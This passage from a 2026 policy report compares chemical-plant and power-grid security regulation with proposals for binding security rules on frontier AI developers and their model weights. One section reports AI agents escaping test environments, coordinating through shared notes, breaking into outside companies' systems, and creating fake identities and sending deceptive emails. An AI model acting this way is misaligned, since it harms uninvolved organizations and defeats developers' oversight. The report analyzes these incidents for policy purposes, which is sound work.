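| March 2023 | CIP-003-9 | Low-impact sites must be able to cut off vendors' remote access |
| June 2025 | CIP-015-1 | Monitoring inside networks |
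| March 2026 | CIP-003-11 | Login checks and detection of malicious traffic at low-impact sites |
| March 2026 | CIP-002-8 | New definition of a control center |
| March 2026 | Eleven revised standards | Use of virtualization, from April 2028 |
| August 2026 | CIP-015-2 | Revised monitoring rule |
| September 2026 | CIP-014-4 | Stricter assessment of physical risk, from October 2028 |

The April 2028 date comes from Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The August approval was uncontested, and Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026) calls the order about as short as FERC orders get.

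The White House has also acted outside this process. On August 26, 2026, an executive order declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the bulk power system, according to Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026). The order covers equipment at 69 kilovolts and above and includes software. A president can issue such an order much faster than NERC can adopt a standard because the industry does not vote on it, but a later president can revoke it just as quickly.

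FERC is also bringing a new group of companies under the reliability rules. On July 16, 2026, it ordered NERC to submit standards by December 31 for data centers and other large computing sites, including those that run AI, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). Until now, most such sites have counted as ordinary customers. Their demand can change almost instantly, which can destabilize grid voltage. On October 21, NERC asked FERC to approve two new categories of company, the owners and the operators of these sites, so that it can register them and hold them to its standards. The order covers the danger that data centers pose to the grid, not how well they protect their own computers.

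## Which security rules bind frontier AI developers today?

AI companies still mostly decide for themselves how to protect the computers inside data centers and the AI models stored on them. As of early December 2026, no federal law set security standards for frontier AI developers. Some states and the European Union had binding rules, but the state rules mostly governed what companies disclose rather than how well they protect their systems.

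### What needs protecting, and from whom

A trained model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on weights because they combine everything that went into the model, including data, research and computing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid those costs, could run the model for less than a cent per thousand words, and could ignore the developer's restrictions. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

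Weights are also easier to guard than other secrets. They can take up terabytes, so defenders have a better chance of noticing someone copying them, and few employees need to read all of them. Research ideas are harder to protect because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain such ideas.

An attacker could also sabotage a model during training, or steal one of the copies that developers save along the way in case a run fails. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for this setting. They rely heavily on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but the machines in a training cluster exchange enormous amounts of data with one another, and inspecting that traffic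 may not be feasible. Developers therefore either treat training sites as ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls.

RAND's 2024 report sorts defenses against weight theft into five levels, according to the attacker they would probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
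- Level 4 stops the routine operations of the most capable state agencies.
- Level 5 stops those agencies' top-priority operations.

*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the middle and outer levels similarly. A draft by other researchers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, begins to turn the top level into detailed requirements and assumes attackers whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art". No American law requires a developer to reach any of the five levels.

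### Agents that entered other companies' systems

RAND's levels measure how well a model is protected against theft. In 2026, developers also had to deal with models that broke into other people's systems. The models were acting as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, and most of the break-ins happened while developers or outside testers were evaluating the models' hacking skills.

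The best-known case came in July, when a large number of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the behavior back to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later used the notes to divide up work. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026).

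Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In August, Meta became the third large developer to report a breach. A testing contractor, Irregular, had set up an evaluation incorrectly, which gave Meta's model internet access. The model broke into another company's systems and made unauthorized changes.

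The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem in July. It counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by an Anthropic model and two by an OpenAI model. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviors, so they are not 19 separate incidents. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring.

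Some of these cases are better evidence than others that models can escape their developers' control. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to contain them. Anthropic's and Meta's models had internet access because of human mistakes, and the British testers had given theirs access on purpose and turned off key safeguards. But in every case the model attacked a target nobody had assigned to it, so fixing the test setup would solve only part of the problem.

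The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies over possible deceptive practices and risks to consumers. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), links the investigation to the break-ins, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups cited the summer's incidents and asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies.

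### From company promises to binding law

The arrangements now in place run from promises that a company can rewrite on its own to laws with fines.

| Arrangement | Security requirement | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety frameworks | Whatever the company sets | Mainly the company | None in the framework itself |
| Commerce Department testing agreements | None; the tests cover what models can do | Federal testers | None |
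| Executive order of June 2026 | None for developers in general | Federal reviewers, if a company submits a model | None, though a company could lose contracts |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Controls to keep models out of other systems | Company staff, an auditor the company hires, and a board committee | None |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mostly published safety plans and incident reports; audits in Illinois | State officials, and auditors in Illinois | In California, up to $1 million per violation |
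| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The companies' frameworks commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's framework once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is the free-rider problem again, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden while its competitors catch up.

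The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with major developers to test models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks before release. The agreements are voluntary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The center can tell a developer that a model is dangerous, but the agreements do not let it block a release.

President Trump's order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, added a second kind of review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that this does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing,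 preclearance, or permitting requirement". Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical draft that allowed 90 days, because he was concerned it would stifle innovation.

A developer that stays out of the review faces no penalty. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a developer may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other companies' models. The review is therefore closest to the rules that are voluntary to enter but carry commercial rewards.

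In August, the administration agreed on the details with the leading companies and decided not to publish them. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not define state-of-the-art abilities or national security risks. It appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the submitted model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that limits employee access and keeps detailed access logs. These protections are the closest thing to a federal rule on securing model weights, but they last at most 30 days and apply only to companies that volunteer, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone follows them.

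### The White House accord

On September 29, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they promised that their companies would monitor their models during training and use, assign an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results.

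The controls are meant to detect dangers such as models helping with biological weapons, and to keep models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. They respond to the summer's incidents. But the published summaries of the accord mention no duty to protect model weights from theft, so a company could satisfy all four layers and still have weak defenses against a foreign intelligence agency.

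The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". Administration officials met with the companies on December 3 and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they will "aim" to have the board committees meet. The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has missed a commitment, but not whether its controls work, because the companies write the standards and choose the auditors, as chemical companies once did.

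The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### State and European law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. The law makes formerly voluntary promises enforceable but sets no minimum level of security. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law probably would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge.

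New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois goes further and requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. California passed laws this fall that create a process for validating AI auditors. This could matter a good deal if more states require audits, because companies have reason to pick lenient auditors.

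The EU AI Act comes closest to a binding security standard. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. American developers must comply if they offer these models in the EU. The word "adequate" leaves a lot to the regulator's judgment, much as CFATS' performance standards did.

### Companies that ask for rules, and a White House that resists

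In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). It had already published a blueprint for a federal framework with severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a link between compliance and government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the blueprint for presenting these measures as a list, when the most important ones depend on steps that must come first. For example, auditors need an agreed standard, and AI training still lacks a proven one for security.

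Anthropic has drafted its own AI bill and shared it with members of Congress. Its stated aim is to guard against the most serious risks without stifling innovation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The plan behind the draft would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. They would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators.

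Industry leaders have also warned of the dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). These warnings may be sincere, but Anthropic's draft also contains terms a company would want for business reasons. The draft would override some state laws, and only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, which would require persuading a federal judge in Washington.

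Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and the stock market, and he has resisted anything that could slow the industry. The June order describes its approach as a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation", and Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competitors. Senator Paul made nearly the same argument against CFATS.

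Ferguson's worry has some basis, but Anthropic's size thresholds would spare small companies most of the direct cost. Smaller developers have a similar complaint about the unpublished voluntary framework. They told Nolan that customers might prefer "government-approved" models from the few large companies that took part in the discussions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". So avoiding a statute has not removed the risk of favoring large companies, and it has made the rules harder to see.

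### What Congress is considering

Several proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model, but they differ on who decides and when.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release | After a review of abilities useful for cyber, chemical, biological or radiological attacks |
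| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | After certain catastrophic incidents |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, and it has 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would require independent audits and incident reports.

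Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It would make the NSA's review mandatory and allow 30 days for the evaluation, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The grid coalition's 2000 bill had a similar clause, which Congress later left out.

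Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on the scale described in Anthropic's draft. But the draft's test is whether a model poses a risk of such harm, so a judge might not have to wait for the harm to happen.

The power to halt a model would do little about theft, because a foreign agency that had already copied the weights would keep running them after the developer obeyed an order to withdraw the model. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write security standards, but these would cover how organizations use AI agents, not how developers protect their weights.

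In September, Senate negotiators discussed a broader "duty of care". Under it, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate that month wanted states to still be able to pass stricter laws than Congress.

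The dispute over state law has since divided the FRONTIER Act's supporters. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed by early January will expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

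Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They would still need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 to override a Trump veto. AP found no clear consensus on which core ideas could end up in a final law. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, so the next binding rules may come from the states.

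## What do the two cases suggest for frontier AI security?

Most of the AI bills before Congress concern when the government could stop a dangerous model. The chemical plant and grid cases are more useful for deciding how to make a company protect something valuable and dangerous from theft or sabotage. Mitch and colleagues wrote their 2025 RAND study to apply that kind of experience to AI.

### What RAND compared

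They reviewed eight American security regimes, though they count seven in the text. Besides CFATS and the grid's CIP standards, the list includes the rules for nuclear power plants, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and contractors that handle classified or defense information.

They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. A new administration was taking over, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk. Few of the 17 worked at AI companies at the time. The interviews mostly explored how the government could help developers, so the proposals for binding rules rest largely on the case studies.

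The grid and chemical rules address weak links and harm to outsiders, while other security rules protect sensitive data, such as patients' records or military secrets. Mitch and colleagues find similar reasons for regulating AI security. A thief could use a stolen model to harm the public, a federal agency could rely on a model that someone had tampered with, and developers in a race may skimp on security because they expect their rivals to.

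They then sketch four ways to govern AI security and rate each one.

| Model | Who would run it | Expected security | Expected compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards for high-risk developers (SAFE-AI) | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Authorization to supply federal agencies (SecureAI) | FedRAMP, the federal cloud security program | Medium | Medium | Medium |
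| Industry certification (FASSO) | A consortium of developers | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues write that there is too little public data on companies' security to conclude firmly which approach protects best. CFATS is a reason for caution about the top row because it had legal authority from the start but approved no security plans for more than five years.

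### Proposals that borrow from the older industries

SAFE-AI closely resembles CFATS. Developers would register their models, the regulator would assign them to risk tiers, and those in the upper tiers would write security plans for the regulator to review and inspect. Congress would have to pass a law to create it.

FASSO, the industry consortium, is closer to the chemical industry's Security Code. Developers would join voluntarily, follow standards drafted by a committee, and publicly lose their certification if they failed to fix problems. One improvement on the code is that the consortium would accredit the outside auditors and compare their findings with a written standard, whereas in 2002 a chemical company could choose a fire chief who only confirmed that a fence existed.

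Mitch and colleagues doubt that a consortium could make developers comply, arguing that industry-led regimes still depend on powers the government grants. That is true of NERC, but no federal law makes merchants follow the payment card standard. Most follow it because they need to accept cards. An AI developer would need a comparable reason to join a consortium, such as customers or insurers who insist on certification.

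None of the four models copies the grid's arrangement, in which an industry-based body drafts the rules and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. Mitch and colleagues classify the grid as a hybrid of government and industry, but in each of their AI regimes, either government or industry would be in charge alone.

A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *The Invisible Backbone*, comes somewhat closer. It recommends that Congress have CISA form a task force to check how well AI data centers guard their buildings and computers and vet their staff. The task force would then develop enforceable standards with the companies. The group also wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would bring incident reporting duties and a lead federal agency.

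In 2024, the White House declined to designate space systems and the bioeconomy as critical infrastructure sectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI is different because no existing regulator covers its risks. Even so, designating AI would mostly improve coordination, and the binding standards would depend on CISA, which has lost most of its chemical security staff.

Von Knebel studied the Security Code partly to find lessons for AI standards, and he argues that it shaped CFATS. If so, a voluntary code can serve as a rough draft of a law. He suggests that AI standards could start fairly weak, since the chemical industry tightened its own over time, but warns that weak standards may create a false sense of security. The studies of pollution under Responsible Care support the warning, because they found little sign that stricter checks improved results.

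### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The number of companies is the clearest difference, and it mostly makes AI easier to regulate. CFATS received information from about 40,000 facilities and at one point had about 3,120 security plans that nobody had started to review. If ten frontier developers had three sites each, reviewing all 30 plans would take ten months even at the program's late-2012 pace of three approvals a month. Mitch and colleagues expect that having few developers would allow closer and more tailored oversight. A regulator would also be unlikely to overlook a company training a frontier model the way Homeland Security overlooked the fertilizer business in West, Texas.

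The number of regulated developers stays small only if the rule is limited to the largest ones. SAFE-AI's lowest tier would include models far below the frontier, whose developers would have to register and certify their own compliance. A small industry also gives each company more influence over its regulator, and the government depends on some of these companies for its own AI systems.

AI resembles the chemical industry in that much of the harm from a theft would fall on outsiders. An AI developer has more to lose than the owner of a few stolen drums of chemicals, since its model weights may be its most valuable asset. But its loss would be mainly commercial, while the thief could use the model to harm anyone. A theft of weights is also harder to reverse than a blackout, because the thief can make more copies.

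There is less evidence about how much harm a security lapse at an AI developer could do than there was for chemical plants. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that little precedent shows how such a lapse could cause great harm to society, whereas chemical accidents had shown what a toxic cloud could do. Congress regulated chemical plants without waiting for an attack on one, but it took five years to act.

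Companies in all three industries are tempted to skimp on security because of competition. AI developers are racing one another, and former employees of some labs have described a lax approach to security. In the chemical and grid industries, companies that paid for protection wanted a law that made their competitors pay too.

The grid's weak-link argument fits AI less well. One utility's failure can spread over power lines to its neighbors within minutes, but stealing a copy of one developer's model does not disable another's. In AI, the links run mainly from developers to their customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a flaw in one widely used model can spread to the systems that other companies build on it.

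Foreign states are a harder problem for an AI regulator than they were for CFATS, which Congress designed mainly with terrorists in mind. SAFE-AI's results-based standards would generally aim for Levels 3 and 4 of the five security levels RAND introduced in 2024. Level 4 stops routine operations by the most capable state agencies, but a developer could comply fully and still lose its weights to an agency that made stealing them a top priority. Among the four models, only SecureAI includes Level 5, and only in its strictest tier, for systems handling secret government data.

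AI developers also have to let strangers use the models they are protecting, whereas a chemical plant can keep customers away from its most dangerous tank. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that it could take years just to develop the option of securing some model weights against state attackers, because large numbers of untrusted users have access to the models.

These problems suggest that the government would have to help developers as well as inspect them. Federal agencies could share intelligence, test developers' defenses, and screen employees for links to foreign intelligence services. The CFATS watchlist checks are a precedent for the screening, since chemical companies could not run them alone. But those checks looked for links to terrorism, not to foreign intelligence services. AI companies also depend heavily on foreign-born researchers, and strict screening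 could make them lose people they need.

Another weakness in the comparison is how quickly AI changes. Anthropic claims that its Mythos model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, while a year earlier AI models were finding fewer than a hundred, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The grid's latest rule for low-impact sites, by contrast, took three years from the start of drafting to FERC's approval. A chemical industry representative quoted by von Knebel recommended evaluating a program every five to seven years to keep it from becoming outdated. AI security rules would need review much more often.

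Finally, AI lacks an agreed security standard that Congress could make binding. NERC had 90 written reliability standards before the 2005 law passed, and the chemical industry had its code and published methods for assessing plants. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in Levels 2 to 4 of RAND's scale with five sets of existing standards. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how people and software interact with model weights and having a team try to steal the weights as a test.

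Developers would have existing standards to build on, however. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adding a supplement for AI training clusters to the government's controls for high-impact systems. CFATS also only partly fits the pattern, because Homeland Security set 18 results that plants had to achieve instead of making the industry code binding. The lack of an AI standard is therefore a bigger obstacle to a law like section 215 than to one like section 550.

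### The case for staying voluntary

Speed is the best argument for voluntary arrangements. The American Chemistry Council adopted its Security Code less than nine months after September 11, 2001, and its members had to finish upgrading their most dangerous plants by the end of 2003. The federal program did not approve its first security plans until 2012. NERC's temporary cybersecurity standard went from its first ballot to board approval in about three months.

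CSET argues that the government can already do a good deal without new laws, such as sharing threat intelligence and helping companies agree on best practices. Developing those practices would also show what a later law could reasonably require. For example, it might show that no developer can yet meet a particular standard for resisting misuse.

Defenders can also point out that developers have strong reasons to protect their models and the money and expertise to do it. The government may know less about the technology than the companies it regulates. Detailed rules can encourage companies to focus on compliance instead of thinking about attackers, and the cost falls hardest on small firms. Many small businesses report that security rules for defense contractors are a barrier to defense work.

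Voluntary programs can have benefits that inspections do not. Von Knebel writes that under Responsible Care, large chemical companies helped smaller ones cut toxic emissions by sharing technical knowledge. Some insurance brokers offered the program's members discounts of up to 30 percent on environmental liability coverage. He thinks legal liability could be an especially strong incentive for AI developers.

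The last argument is that the United States could lose its lead if American developers have to follow strict rules and Chinese ones do not.

The chemical record weakens the argument for voluntary rules based on their speed, because ACC's quick action covered only its members' plants, about 7 percent of the sites on EPA's list. A voluntary AI program could cover more of its industry, since a handful of large developers make up most of the frontier, but someone would still need to check what they did. A study von Knebel quotes found that Responsible Care members received fewer, and possibly more lenient, government inspections. A voluntary program can therefore reduce outside scrutiny even if it doesn't improve companies' behavior.

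Foreign competition is a weaker objection to security rules than to rules that delay a model's release. A rival that steals an American model benefits from the training without paying for it, so security helps preserve the American lead. But security also slows research. Engineers lose time when fewer of them can access the weights, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that containing an intrusion in a training cluster can mean giving up expensive computing time. Whether a rule helps or hurts that lead depends on how much time developers lose to it and how likely a theft would be without it. Mitch and colleagues rate the burden only as high, medium or low, which is too rough to settle the question.

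### One developer under two rules

Suppose a developer trains a model at a leased data center using 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that allow training to resume after a failure. The developer guards the final weights closely but keeps the checkpoints on an ordinary storage system that 200 employees can use. Anyone who copies a late checkpoint has most of the value of the finished model.

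| | Rule modeled on section 215 | Rule modeled on CFATS |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirements | An independent body, with a vote by industry and other groups | The regulator |
| What the developer must do | Follow specific standards, such as logging access to weights | Write a plan that achieves a stated result, such as preventing theft of the model |
| Who decides what needs protection | The standard | The regulator ranks the developer, which then identifies its critical systems |
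| Who checks | The body's auditors, under the regulator's supervision | Federal reviewers and inspectors |
| How long the original took | 22 months from the law to enforceable standards, most of them already written | 6 months from the law to the rules, then more than 5 years to the first approved plan |
| When the authority ends | No set date | After three years, unless Congress renews it |

Under the rule modeled on section 215, the result depends on what the standard covers. If it covers "model weights and checkpoints", auditors can ask for the access records, find the 200 employees and propose a fine. If it covers only the weights of finished models, the developer has broken no rule. The regulator could order the drafting body to close the gap, but that would take about three years at the pace of the grid's latest low-impact rule.

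Under the rule modeled on CFATS, the developer would have to explain how it prevents theft of the model, and a competent reviewer would ask about checkpoints. The regulator could reject the plan until the developer protected them, although it could not order a particular measure, such as cutting the 200 employees to 20. If the reviewer also missed the problem, the regulator would approve a plan that left the model exposed. The CFATS approach could therefore respond to new dangers faster, but it would depend much more on the reviewers' skill.

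SAFE-AI combines parts of both. This developer would fall into its top tier, which starts at 10²⁶ operations. It would have to adopt fixed controls and write a plan for stopping more capable attackers. Government hackers would test its defenses, and it would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The penalties would also be larger than the grid's. Suppose the developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue and leaves a critical violation unfixed for 30 days. At the grid's maximum of about $1 million a day, it would owe up to $30 million. Under SAFE-AI's example figures of $10 million plus $5 million a day, it would owe $160 million, which is below the suggested cap of 2 percent of revenue, or $200 million.

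### Design choices and the objections to them

Letting the industry draft the standards would bring in expertise that the government may lack. Section 215 limits the risk of weak standards by letting FERC order a standard on a subject the industry would rather avoid. But the AI industry is so concentrated that a few companies could control the drafting. If the six companies that signed the White House accord had one vote each and a standard needed a two-thirds majority, any three could block it. NERC spreads its votes among ten groups, and an AI body would need to include cloud providers, customers and independent security experts. Even with a fairer vote, a regulator that can only send drafts back may have to accept a flawed one, as FERC did in 2008. An AI law could let the regulator issue a temporary rule that applied until the industry produced an acceptable standard.

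The regulator, not the company, should decide which developers and systems the rule covers. When utilities decided for themselves what the grid rules covered, many found that they had nothing critical. SAFE-AI would base coverage on the amount of computing used in a training run, which is easy to state and fairly hard to hide. The objection is that computing is a crude measure of danger, because a company could stop just short of the threshold and better training methods may produce equally capable models with less computing. A government test of what a model can do would be more direct, but outsiders would find it hard to challenge if it were secret. Regulators can also misjudge risk, as Homeland Security did for years with its models of chemical plants. Whatever test the law uses, the regulator would need to be able to revise it quickly.

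A rule also needs trained inspectors before its deadlines arrive, as the early years of CFATS showed. Mitch and colleagues describe similar problems at the office that enforces health privacy rules, which lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose, and at FedRAMP, where delays led some federal agencies to use unapproved cloud services.

Self-certification is a poor substitute for outside audits. When the health department began auditing a sample of organizations, it found widespread noncompliance. In 2019, auditors found that defense contractors, which the Pentagon had allowed to certify their own compliance, had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication.

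But waiting for inspectors leaves models unprotected. The government could begin with its own teams of hackers, but CISA's team shrank in 2025. Private auditors could fill some of the gap if the regulator accredited and supervised them. The payment card industry shows why supervision matters. Some of its approved scanning tools missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

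A law could keep up with the technology by stating the results developers must achieve and leaving the methods to guidance that the regulator updates often. CFATS also required results and left the methods to guidance, which limited the damage when its cybersecurity guidance went out of date. But it is hard to prove that a developer would stop a foreign intelligence agency, so inspectors would disagree about what was enough. Combining a few fixed controls with broader results, as SAFE-AI does, would give inspectors something definite to check. The fixed controls would still need regular revision, or companies would spend money on outdated defenses.

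Congress should also specify whether a federal AI security law overrides state laws. Section 550 did not address this for chemical plants, which led to a long fight over New Jersey's rules. The case for one national rule is stronger for AI security than it was for chemical plants, because the people at risk from a stolen model do not mostly live near the data center. But if Congress overrides state laws before a federal standard is in force, developers could face no binding rule at all. Congress could let state rules stand until the federal one takes effect, though companies would then have to prepare for both. Settling the question could also lose a bill votes, as the dispute over the FRONTIER Act shows.

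Finally, the 2023 lapse is a strong argument against letting the whole program expire on a fixed date. Supporters of a sunset clause can reply that early AI rules will probably contain mistakes, that an expiration date forces Congress to fix them, and that reluctant members may not vote for a permanent law. Congress could largely address these concerns by making the regulator's authority permanent and having individual technical standards expire. NERC tried something similar with its temporary cybersecurity standard, then kept extending it past the limit in its own procedures. An AI law would therefore need to require a new review before each extension and keep the old standard in force during the review.
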